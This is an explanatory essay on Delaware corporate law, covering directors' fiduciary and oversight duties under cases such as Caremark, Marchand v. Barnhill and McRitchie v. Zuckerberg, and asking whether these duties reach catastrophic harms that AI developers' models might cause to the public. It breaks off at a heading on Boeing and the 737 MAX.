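# Directors' duties to shareholders and AI harms that fall on the public

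## Whom directors serve and what oversight they owe

The directors who govern an American business corporation owe legal duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Customers can sue on a contract, injured bystanders can sue for damages and regulators can enforce safety statutes, but directors do not have to run the company for the benefit of any of them. Lawyers have argued about this arrangement since at least the 1930s. Artificial intelligence has made the argument more important because many researchers, and some executives of the companies that build the most advanced systems, think a bad enough failure could kill very large numbers of people who own no part of the company responsible.

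An externality, in economics, is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who carry out an activity. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Two much larger externalities dominate the debate about AI. Catastrophic harm means mass death or damage on a very large scale, and existential harm means human extinction or a comparably serious permanent loss.

Suppose the board of a Delaware AI company is deciding whether to release a new model. The safety staff report a small chance that someone will use it to start an epidemic. No statute forbids the release, no director has a private interest in it, and the company expects a large profit. The directors read the report, question the staff and vote to release. If an epidemic follows, nearly all the dead will be people with no connection to the company. Who could challenge the vote, and under what law?

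The families of the dead could sue the company for damages, and the state could prosecute if the company had broken a statute. Neither action would rest on the directors' duties. Directors owe those duties to the company, so a claim for breaching them belongs to the company, and the only outsiders who can normally bring it are stockholders suing on the company's behalf.

### Why Delaware matters

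The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations between its directors and stockholders, wherever its offices are. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has no juries, hears most of the important disputes about directors' conduct, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. Four of the five developers in the table below are Delaware companies.

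| Developer | Company | Legal form | State of incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Public benefit corporation | Delaware |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet Inc., its parent | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
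| xAI | SpaceX, its parent since February 2026 | Ordinary corporation | Texas |

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' interests with the interests of others the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. SpaceX was a Delaware company until it moved to Texas in 2024. A Texas statute presumes that directors act in good faith, and a plaintiff must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, Samantha Hale Crispin, a partner at the law firm Baker Botts, told Bloomberg Government. In Delaware, the presumption comes from court decisions.

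### Care, loyalty and the limits on both

Directors owe two basic fiduciary duties, which are duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and put its interests ahead of their own.

Judges usually describe the beneficiary of both duties as "the corporation and its stockholders", which leaves out everyone else. In a solvent company the interests of the two seldom conflict, since the stockholders own whatever is left after the company has paid its debts. In an August 2026 ruling about the aircraft maker Boeing, the Court of Chancery described directors as acting in good faith when they "believe they are reasonably performing their duties in stockholders' best interests", as quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark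 Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the same court held that directors serve stockholders only as investors in the directors' own company, regardless of what else those stockholders own.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a board's decision is valid if the directors were informed, had no conflicting interest and acted in good faith. A stockholder who thinks the directors chose badly has to prove that they did not meet one of these conditions. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under The Business Judgment Rule* recounts a case in which the Massachusetts-based grocery chain Market Basket had dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. He had to show that the directors had acted for some purpose other than the company's interests, and he failed, so the judge could uphold the dismissal without thinking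 it wise.

Charter clauses give directors further protection. Since 1986 a Delaware statute has let a company write into its charter that directors will not pay damages for breaching the duty of care, which lawyers call exculpation. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law, so a stockholder who wants money from the directors of a company with such a clause must prove something worse than carelessness. The rule and the clause both protected directors in a case from June 2026, in which a stockholder sued over a biotech company's abandoned plan to list its shares. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim because the stockholder had not alleged enough against each director to suggest bad faith, and because disagreement with a board's decision does not by itself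 rebut the presumption in the board's favour.

The form of the lawsuit is a third obstacle. A stockholder who complains of harm to the company must normally sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and any money the defendants pay goes to the company. Because the board ordinarily decides whether the company will sue, the stockholder must first ask the board to act or give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could judge the request impartially. Many derivative suits end at this stage, before the stockholder has the right to question witnesses or demand further documents.

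The vote to release the model would easily meet all of these standards, because the directors informed themselves, had no private interest in the decision and believed that the release would profit the company. If a stockholder who lost money afterward argued that the directors had misjudged the odds, a Delaware judge would not second-guess them. The family of someone who died in the epidemic could not bring such a suit unless they held shares.

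### The duty of oversight

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions. But many corporate disasters follow from problems that directors made no decision about because nobody told them, and the Delaware courts have developed a separate duty of oversight for those cases.

The duty of oversight takes its usual name from Caremark, a health care company that paid doctors for consulting and research while some of those doctors prescribed its products to Medicare patients. Federal law prohibits payments that induce such referrals. After a four-year investigation the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and its fines and reimbursements came to about $250 million. Stockholders had begun suing the directors on the company's behalf in August 1994, the day after the first indictment, to recover its losses. The two sides settled, and Chancellor William Allen had to decide whether the settlement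 was fair to the company, which meant judging how strong the claim had been.

In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) thought the claim that the directors had breached their duty was very weak. He reasoned that neither the scale of the losses nor the board's failure to predict them suggested a breach. Caremark had an internal audit plan and guidelines against paying for referrals, and a board committee had received an outside auditor's report that found no material weakness in the company's controls. The plaintiffs dropped their initial demand that directors who were also executives give up stock options, and the settlement consisted of board resolutions and a new compliance committee.

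The case is famous for the standard that Allen set out along the way. Directors must try to make sure that information about the company's compliance with the law reaches them, but only a sustained or systematic failure to exercise oversight will make them liable. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard and gave it the form that judges still use. A plaintiff can win in either of two ways:

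- by showing that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up any system of reporting or controls; or
- by showing that they had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Both routes require bad faith. The directors must have known, in effect, that they were not doing their job; slowness, poor judgment and even serious carelessness are not enough. The *Stone* court also placed the duty of oversight within the duty of loyalty, although the stockholders in *Caremark* had sued for a breach of the duty of care. This matters because an exculpation clause shields directors from paying for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The duty of oversight is therefore one of the few ways directors can have to pay their own money for failing to pay attention.

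Oversight claims against directors are hard to win. Allen described the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and later results have supported his view. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million over its employees' breaches of anti-money-laundering law, but the directors won because they had put considerable resources into compliance. In 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the board of General Motors over defects that had injured and killed its customers. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the stockholders in effect argued that it should have had a better one.

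### The Blue Bell case

*Marchand v. Barnhill* showed that a stockholder could get past these obstacles. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company with a Delaware charter, made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that sickened eight adults, three of whom died. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran short of cash and accepted money from an investment fund on terms that diluted the existing stockholders.

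One of those stockholders, Jack Marchand, obtained board minutes and other company records and based his complaint on them. He alleged that federal and state inspectors had repeatedly found faults at the plants from 2009 onward, including condensation dripping into open cartons. The company recorded five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew of these results, but the minutes contain no sign that they told the board. The only mention of sanitation in the 2014 minutes is a remark that an outside audit had gone well. On 13 February 2015, Texas health officials notified the company that their own tests had found listeria. The board met on 19 February and did not discuss it. It first discussed the subject on 25 February, after a limited recall had begun.

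The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside auditors, government inspectors visited its plants, and managers reported to the board on operations. The court thought Marchand was complaining that the controls had worked badly, which is not enough for a claim under *Caremark*.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in June 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Writing for the court, Strine (2019) replied that manuals and inspections were evidence of what managers were doing but not of any effort by the directors to keep themselves informed. Marchand alleged that the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to bring safety reports to the board. General discussion of operations did not make up for this, since managers at any company will mention operations at any board meeting.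 For a company that sold one kind of food, safety was "essential and mission critical", and the directors had to "try" in good faith to monitor it.

Marchand also had to show that the board could not impartially decide whether to sue its own executives. He needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors who held eight of the fifteen votes, and the lower court had counted only seven. The Supreme Court added the vote of W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the Kruse family, which ran Blue Bell. The family had also led a fundraising campaign to put his name on a college building.

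The court decided only that the suit could go ahead. It assumed that Marchand's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and let him gather evidence. After noting the three deaths, the chief justice turned to the injury at issue in the suit: "Less consequentially, but nonetheless important for this litigation, stockholders also suffered losses". Any damages would go to Blue Bell and, through it, to its stockholders. The families of the dead would receive nothing from the suit, even if Marchand proved the board's neglect, and would have to bring their own claims.

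The case went to trial in February 2026. A Blue Bell executive testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011 and that Paul Kruse, then chief executive, had stopped further testing and sent the ice cream out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Kruse said the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable but noted that their testimony about the reporting system drew skepticism from the court. The court appears not to have ruled by early October.

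### Oversight claims since 2019

*Marchand* made oversight suits easier to start, and some have led to large settlements. A claim that directors of the drug distributor Cencora had ignored suspiciously large shipments of opioids settled for $111 million. Meta's stockholders sued over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and settled for $190 million, Bloomberg Government reports. Marchand could hardly have written his complaint without internal company documents. Delaware legislators have since narrowed stockholders' access to such documents, partly in response to the growing number of oversight suits.

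In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, as well as directors, owe a duty of oversight, though only within their own areas of responsibility. At an AI company, those officers would include the executive in charge of safety. Matera notes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that lawyers still debate this extension but that it greatly widens the doctrine's practical reach. He adds that senior officers often work closer to a company's algorithmic systems than the board does.

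The *Boeing* ruling of August 2026 shows the limits of directors' liability for poor oversight. A door plug had blown out of a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet because workers had removed its bolts and not put them back. Stockholders argued that the board had ignored dozens of warnings. But Boeing had reformed its governance after two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and its board had a safety committee and received constant reports. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* quotes Justice Morgan Zurn, who dismissed the suit, as writing that "Delaware law does not hold corporate fiduciaries liable merely because a generalized risk materialized". Together with *Marchand*, the decision suggests that liability depends far more on whether the board was monitoring risk than on how dangerous the product was. Neither court set a limit on the risk that directors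 may accept on the public's behalf.

Nobody yet knows how a Delaware judge would apply these cases to AI. No Delaware court had ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk when Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) surveyed the field in mid-May in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, and no such ruling seems to have appeared since. Most commentators expect the ordinary test to apply. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera argues that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. On this view, a court would look for minutes showing that the board discussed AI risks, records of testing, and a reliable way to report problems upward. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, lists a company whose whole business is AI among the settings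 where a claim might succeed, but finds no clear way to tell from the cases which risks are mission-critical.

On that reading, a developer's directors who never asked for safety reports would be in roughly the same position as Blue Bell's. A board that studied its staff's warning and released the model anyway would be more like Boeing's and would probably win.

Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that a stockholder has brought a derivative suit against Alphabet's directors in a California federal court. The stockholder alleges that the directors ignored signs that the company was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The suit seeks a remedy for the harm to Alphabet from a costly wave of litigation. Artists and others whose work or voices the company used would have to bring their own suits.

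## The view that harm to the public lies outside directors' duties

One answer to the problem is that directors' duties do not and should not cover harm to the public. On this view, legislators should improve damages suits, criminal law and regulation if these would do too little for people like the families in the epidemic example.

The fullest judicial statement of the view is *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 30 April 2024. The plaintiff argued that directors had to limit the damage their company did to everyone else. He lost even though he based this duty on the stockholders' own financial interests rather than on concern for outsiders.

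### The suit against Meta

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who runs a website about corporate governance, sued in October 2022. His argument started from the usual formula that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. He pointed out that most stockholders are diversified, owning small stakes in many companies because this lowers risk without lowering the expected return. Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and the law requires many of them to diversify.

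An investor who holds shares across the whole market earns roughly what the market earns. McRitchie argued that the market follows the economy over time, so if Meta makes an extra dollar by doing two dollars of damage to other businesses, its diversified stockholders end up poorer. He concluded that directors who serve those stockholders must take that damage into account. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) called this the diversified-investor model and contrasted it with the firm-specific model, his name for the rule that directors serve stockholders only as investors in that one company.

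McRitchie took his examples of damage from press reports on leaked company documents. Internal research had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. A change to Facebook's algorithm had increased engagement but, according to internal memos, made the site "an angrier place". Drug cartels, human traffickers and people spreading false claims about vaccines used the platforms. McRitchie alleged that Meta's board treated such problems as risks only when they threatened Meta. The board had cited $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 the company spent $44 billion buying back its own shares.

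He also alleged a conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of Meta's equity, worth about $67.6 billion, and a majority of its votes. Meta required its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock. People with so much of their wealth in one company gain when it profits at the economy's expense. If the court had accepted this as a conflict, the business judgment rule would not have applied, and the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair, the strictest test Delaware judges apply.

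McRitchie knew that he was asking for a large change, so he also suggested that the court could run a pilot, applying the diversified-investor model only to "systemically significant" corporations whose operations have an outsized effect on the economy. He gave Meta as the obvious example. The leading AI developers would also be strong candidates.

Frederick Alexander runs The Shareholder Commons, a group that urges investors to protect their whole portfolios. His *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* stressed that McRitchie did not claim that Meta's directors owed anything to its users or to citizens of countries it had helped to destabilize, or that the conduct had hurt Meta's own finances. The suit therefore tested the situation that matters most for AI, in which a company profits from an activity that hurts other people. Even a victory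 would have protected the public only indirectly, since a death would have counted only to the extent that it lowered the value of stockholders' portfolios.

### Why the court rejected the theory

Meta's directors agreed that they managed the company for its stockholders' interests as investors in Meta. They said the law required this, and Laster accepted their argument. He conceded that no Delaware court had ever stated the rule explicitly, but thought it was too basic for anyone to have mentioned: "Fish don't talk about water." He had to infer it from decisions on related questions, relying mainly on three Delaware Supreme Court rulings.

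In *Unocal* (1985), where an oil company was resisting a hostile bid, the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors judging the threat could consider the bid's effect on creditors, customers, employees and "perhaps even the community generally". Laster read this passage narrowly. On his reading, directors still had to act in the stockholders' best interests, and they could respond to harm to employees or neighbours because it can turn into harm to the company.

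*Revlon* (1986) supports him better. The cosmetics company had fought off a bidder by swapping 10 million of its shares for notes, a form of debt. When the notes fell in price, the directors favoured a friendly buyer, partly because it had promised to support the notes' value. The Supreme Court held that this breached the duty of loyalty. A board may look after other groups only if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders", and once Revlon was up for sale, helping noteholders could not benefit its stockholders. Yet the noteholders had all been stockholders a few weeks earlier, and many probably still were. If directors had to consider their stockholders' other investments, Revlon's own notes would have been the first to consider.

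In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a creditor's argument that directors of a company close to insolvency owed duties to its creditors. Even when a company is insolvent, creditors gain only the right to sue on its behalf, and the directors still owe them no duty of their own. Laster thought the same was true of customers, suppliers and employees. Someone hurt by an AI system who had never dealt with its maker would seem to have a weaker claim than a creditor, who at least has a contract.

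Other cases separate what people are owed as stockholders from what they are owed in some other role. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company about to sell a division for roughly $700 a share first used a contractual right to buy back retired executives' shares at $162.46. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty in using that right, because it came from a contract and did not attach to the shares generally. Laster also noted that in decades of merger litigation no Delaware court had asked whether the seller's stockholders also owned shares in the buyer, though many must have. This is weaker evidence than *Revlon*, because courts mostly answer the arguments lawyers make, and apparently no lawyer had raised this question.

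Laster then turned to the duty's origins. In 1832 the chancellor of New York ruled on directors who had obtained a charter to mine coal and then used the stockholders' money to speculate in shares. He held that directors who misapply a company's funds are liable for the loss. According to Laster, the duty arose because stockholders gave others their capital to manage, and it has only ever covered that capital and its growth. Stockholders, he wrote, "do not entrust their hopes and dreams to the corporation". Even E. Merrick Dodd, the law professor who argued in 1932 that companies should also serve society, accepted that this was the existing law.

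As a fallback, McRitchie argued that the law should change. Laster replied that a trial court could not overturn the Supreme Court's decisions, and that he would not have been persuaded anyway. He relied heavily on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who had pointed out that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for society. For example, an investor who owns all the firms in an industry would gain if they produced less and charged more. Kahan and Rock also doubted that stockholders would agree on how to solve social problems that had divided them as voters. Another professor, Richard Booth, had objected that investors hold different portfolios, so a manager would not know whose interests to serve. McRitchie had cited Booth in support, although Booth favours the firm-specific model.

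These objections are weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary externalities. Investors may want different wages or prices, but a severe pandemic would damage nearly every portfolio. Directors would still have to estimate a small and disputed probability of disaster, and under McRitchie's theory a judge would then have to review that estimate.

Laster's last reason was that companies can already choose the duty McRitchie wanted. A Delaware charter can confine a company to businesses that do not harm diversified investors, limit the directors' powers in the same way, or restate the duty itself, and Laster drafted sample clauses. Since founders can adopt such terms and investors can favor companies that have them, he saw no need for judges to impose the duty on everyone. This answer works better for a new company than for McRitchie, who could not amend Meta's charter without Zuckerberg's votes.

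### Business risk and legal risk

McRitchie also framed his case as an oversight claim. He argued that Meta had no system for tracking the damage it did to its investors' other holdings, and that the press reports were red flags. This claim failed with his others because the directors had no duty to protect the interests he accused them of failing to monitor. Laster observed that if McRitchie had been right about whom the directors served, the exculpation clause in Meta's charter would not have shielded them.

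A stockholder could avoid this difficulty by complaining only of harm to the company, as Jack Marchand did over Blue Bell. But the duty of oversight has a second limit. Delaware judges hardly ever hold directors liable for failing to oversee the risk that a company's lawful business will turn out badly, which they distinguish from the risk that the company will break the law.

The leading decision came out of the financial crisis. Citigroup had lost heavily on subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit, and its stockholders accused the directors of ignoring signs that the market was failing. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed those claims in February 2009. Perkins Coie's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) explains that, under the ruling, the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or for misjudging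 a business risk. They must still watch for misconduct and illegal acts by employees. According to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009), the only surviving claim concerned a $68 million severance package for the departing chief executive.

Chandler did not say that directors could ignore business risk altogether. Gentile and Christensen (2009), two Delaware lawyers, read his decision as the first to recognize a duty to oversee business risk. They added that "the life of that duty was short", because Chandler had made a claim for breach of it even harder to win than an ordinary oversight claim. In a passage that Laster later quoted, Chandler reasoned that directors create long-term value by taking risks and would take too few if they feared personal liability for losses.

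Two years later, Goldman Sachs's stockholders instead blamed the bank's pay system, which gave employees a fairly steady share of revenue and so, they said, encouraged them to bet recklessly with the stockholders' money. In 2007 Goldman had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own capital. The stockholders alleged that it would have gone bankrupt in the crisis without federal help and an investment from Warren Buffett. Glasscock (2011) dismissed the suit in *In re The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*. He wrote that directors may pursue opportunities as they see fit within the limits of their duties, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess them.

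According to Justia's summary, *In re* (2011), the alleged facts showed at most that the directors had made poor business decisions. The law firm Bayard (2011) thought the ruling might end oversight claims based solely on business risk. But Glasscock dismissed the case because the stockholders had neither asked the board to sue nor justified their failure to ask, so he did not have to decide whether such a claim can ever succeed.

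The distinction has a sensible basis. When a statute sets a limit, a judge can ask whether the board tried to keep the company within it, and does not have to decide where the limit should be. Lawful risks have no such limit, so a judge who held Goldman's directors liable for borrowing too much would have had to decide how much borrowing was right.

The same reasoning would protect the AI board that voted to release its model. To find the directors at fault, a judge would have to decide how large a chance of an epidemic was too large. That looks much more like the question in *Goldman Sachs* than the one in *Caremark*, where the company had broken the law. The banking cases also suggest that the scale of the harm would not change the result. Many people lost their homes and jobs in the financial crisis, but the suits concerned only what Citigroup and Goldman had lost.

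The distinction between breaking the law and accepting a lawful danger is not perfectly clear. In *Marchand*, Strine wrote about the safety of ice cream and not just compliance with food-safety rules, and his reasoning could extend to a dangerous product that no regulation covers. But Blue Bell, the company in that case, was subject to food-safety rules. *Citigroup*, *Goldman Sachs* and *Boeing* would all support directors who studied a lawful danger and accepted it.

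### The policy defence

Supporters of this arrangement can still believe that public harm matters. One of their arguments is that a single goal keeps directors accountable. A director who must serve stockholders, employees, customers and the public can defend almost any decision by pointing to someone it helped, even if it mainly helped the director. If the only goal is financial, stockholders can see whether the company is doing well and replace the board if it is not. Alexander, who supported McRitchie's suit, grants that putting stockholders first encourages people to invest money they may lose and directs the profit motive toward things other people want to buy. He objects that both benefits disappear when a company grows by shrinking the economy around it.

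The accountability argument is weaker in practice than it sounds. Share price is easy to measure, but Delaware directors are supposed to maximize the company's long-term value, which nobody can observe. Because of the business judgment rule, judges rarely ask whether a decision served that goal. Most of the discipline comes from stockholders, who can sell their shares or vote against the directors. At Meta, the other stockholders can't vote out directors whom Zuckerberg supports.

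The other argument is that legislatures should deal with externalities. Laster called the problem "a serious concern" and said that Delaware law recognised it, but thought corporate law was the wrong way to address it. A legislature can ban an activity, tax it or require a licence for it, and the rule applies to every competitor. A fiduciary duty under Delaware law binds only directors of companies that have chosen to incorporate there. The state has about a million people and cannot make companies use its corporate law, so if it tried to regulate externalities for the whole country, companies that objected would incorporate elsewhere. SpaceX's move to Texas shows that even a very large company can leave.

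On this view, corporate law still supports the laws that protect the public. Delaware courts treat directors as disloyal if they knowingly have their company violate positive law, meaning the statutes, regulations and orders that bind it, even if the company profits. The courts therefore reject the argument, made by some economists, that a company should treat a fine as a price and break the law when doing so is profitable. So if legislators restrict a dangerous activity, directors' duties will help to enforce the restriction.

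Laster drew much of this argument from articles by Strine, who wrote while he was a judge that people should stop being surprised when companies pursue profit and should pass stronger regulations instead. Laster noted in a footnote that Strine's views had shifted since he left the bench. By 2021 Strine was arguing that companies had used their power to weaken the political process that was supposed to regulate them, and he had more sympathy for people who wanted to change corporate law itself. He still agreed that Delaware follows the firm-specific model.

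Strine's change of emphasis points to the main weakness of the defence, which is that it assumes legislators will act in time. They could watch the damage from pollution build up and respond to it, but an AI catastrophe might give no such warning. Until a statute is in force, the company largely decides whether to go ahead with a lawful but dangerous release. A defender of the firm-specific model could fairly reply that weak regulation is no reason to think directors would regulate well.

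### What directors may do for the public

Under this view, directors may still consider harm to the public. McRitchie claimed that the firm-specific model prevents directors from considering the costs their company imposes on its stockholders' other investments, but Laster called this a caricature. He wrote that a company that does profound harm to the economy will become a pariah and will not create lasting value for anyone, and that directors "can and should consider those issues" when they decide what is good for the company in the long run. Kramer Levin reports that Meta's lawyers took a similar position, arguing that directors have discretion to consider wider groups but no obligation to do so.

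The difference between permission and obligation matters a great deal for AI. Suppose the board in the epidemic example had voted to delay the release by six months and spend $100 million on further safety work. A stockholder who sued over the lost profit would almost certainly fail. The directors could say that a disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers and staff, and that avoiding it was worth the money. If they honestly believed this, the business judgment rule would protect them just as it protects directors who vote to release, and no judge would check their calculations.

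Jeffrey Gordon, a Columbia law professor whose work Laster discussed, agrees with the result in *McRitchie* but thinks the opinion makes a board's freedom to reduce externalities sound too narrow. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, takes its title from his view that nobody can compel a board to reduce externalities, but the board may choose to. He reads Delaware law as not requiring directors to maximize profit when doing so would create externalities they want to avoid.

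Gordon's evidence is that boards already consider their stockholders' interests outside the company. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a parent company made its Venezuelan subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary unable to expand elsewhere. The Delaware Supreme Court still treated the dividends as an ordinary business judgment, because every stockholder received the same amount per share. Gordon argues that if a board may accommodate a controlling stockholder's other interests, it may also accommodate those of diversified investors. He adds that boards routinely do this, for instance by adopting standard governance practices that large funds prefer across all their holdings.

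Gordon and Laster disagree about how much directors must be able to show. Laster would let them consider the interests of anyone other than the stockholders only as a means of increasing the company's value. Gordon would let a board consider the financial and non-financial interests of its actual stockholders more directly, at least if it frames its reasons partly in terms of the long run. The two positions lead to the same result whenever a link to the company's value is plausible. They could lead to different results if a board gave up a large and fairly certain profit to prevent harm that would never have affected the company.

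The Court of Chancery had dealt with directors who denied any such link in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster ran the classified-advertising site craigslist as a community service and made little effort to increase its profits. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company, and the two men owned the rest. After their relations with eBay broke down, the two men adopted a poison pill, which dilutes the holding of any stockholder who buys more than a set number of shares. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture from eBay. According to *The eBay Decision* (Voss, 2010), no Delaware court had previously considered whether a culture "divorced from any effort to promote shareholder value" could justify a pill.

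Chandler held that it could not. Because Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen to run a for-profit corporation, they had to promote its value for its stockholders, including eBay. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017). He cancelled the pill and an issue of new shares. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* notes that he let stand a separate change to how craigslist elected its directors, although the purpose of that change was to stop eBay from choosing a director on its own.

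The facts of *eBay* support a narrower conclusion than many commentators' view that a for-profit company may pursue nothing but stockholder wealth. Newmark and Buckmaster were using their control against a minority investor, a kind of dispute in which judges examine directors' motives more closely, and they openly disclaimed any financial purpose. Chandler did not order them to charge more for advertisements or to run the site any differently.

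For the board of an ordinary corporation such as Alphabet or Meta, the legal risk of delaying a dangerous model depends mostly on the directors' reasons. They are safe if they do it to protect the company's future, but they invite a lawsuit if they record in the minutes that they are sacrificing the stockholders' money for humanity and expect the company to gain nothing from it. A careful lawyer could usually help them reach the same decision on the safer ground, since a large enough catastrophe would also hurt the company. Directors have the least freedom when the company is up for sale for cash. Under *Revlon*, they must then get the best price for the stockholders, and they could not accept a lower offer even if the buyer promised to handle the technology more carefully.

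A member of the public cannot make a board use this freedom. Gordon leaves the final say to stockholders, who can petition the directors and vote on their performance. Meta's stockholders tried this at the 2022 annual meeting with four proposals about the kinds of harm in McRitchie's complaint. One asked for a report on the risks of putting the company's profits ahead of healthy social systems. The board opposed all four, and Zuckerberg alone had enough votes to defeat them.

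## The view that liability to victims brings public harm inside the duty

Some lawyers think the gap between directors' duties and the public's safety is smaller than *McRitchie* makes it look. They accept the firm-specific model but point out that people injured by a product can sue the company that made it, and that large enough damages cost the stockholders money too. A board protecting its stockholders' money therefore has to consider the people its products might hurt.

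The argument has five steps:

1. The product injures people outside the company.
2. Those people, or the state, can sue.
3. The damages and penalties could be large enough to endanger the company itself, which makes them an enterprise-threatening liability.
4. A danger of that size is a mission-critical risk, which a board must try to monitor under *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell ice cream case.
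5. Directors who make no good-faith attempt to monitor it breach their duty of oversight, and a stockholder can sue them on the company's behalf.

On this view, the directors in the epidemic example must take the possible deaths seriously because the families' claims could ruin the developer. The deaths count for as much as the company would have to pay for them. If the families could not win, perhaps because they could not prove that the model had helped the attacker, the board would lose this reason to worry about the deaths.

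### How a verdict reaches the boardroom

Judges have given directors almost no guidance on AI, but they have decided a growing number of cases about what companies owe to people their AI systems hurt. Martin Petrin, a corporate law professor at York University in Toronto, proposes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) using those cases to work out what directors must do. He finds that courts ask how the company designed and controlled its AI system, what warnings it gave and how it managed the risks, all of which managers decide. The courts do not ask whether the system itself behaved wrongfully.

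A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website, so managers cannot blame such errors on the software. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. Petrin infers from such cases that judges accept some errors as inevitable and look at what the company did to reduce and disclose them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had led her son to kill himself. A federal court in Florida found that the companies behind it had created a foreseeable risk of harm and owed a duty to take precautions. The case later settled. Petrin concludes from it that managers have to consider physical and psychological harm before they release a product.

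Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a narrower argument in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). When a jury finds a design feature unreasonably dangerous, he argues, the company faces legal exposure that its board cannot dismiss as ordinary business risk. Consumer safety then becomes mission-critical, so the board has a duty to monitor it. He compares the effect to that of the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 disclosure rules, which made cybersecurity a matter for boards.

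This would get around the main obstacle in the *Citigroup* and *Goldman Sachs* cases, where the judges declined to hold directors liable for lawful risks that turned out badly. A company that has lost a negligence suit can no longer describe the same conduct as a risky but lawful business. It is less clear how far a Delaware judge would follow Gadinis here. A verdict for an injured person normally orders the company to pay damages but does not forbid it to keep selling the product. Directors could argue that they have studied the likely damages and decided the product is still worth selling. Delaware courts reject that reasoning when a company breaks a statute and treats the fine as a price, but it is much less settled whether they would also reject it for negligence damages.

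Even if they did, the board would only have to pay attention. Gadinis himself says that the duty of oversight "requires attention without specifying conclusions", so the board in the epidemic example could still vote to release its model.

Petrin also expects personal fault to matter less over time. He thinks that as AI systems take over more decisions, the law will and should hold the company itself responsible and judge managers mainly on whether they set up sound processes. Victims might then find it easier to sue, because they would not have to identify an individual who made a mistake. Directors would have less reason to fear having to pay damages themselves.

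### Boeing and the 737 MAX

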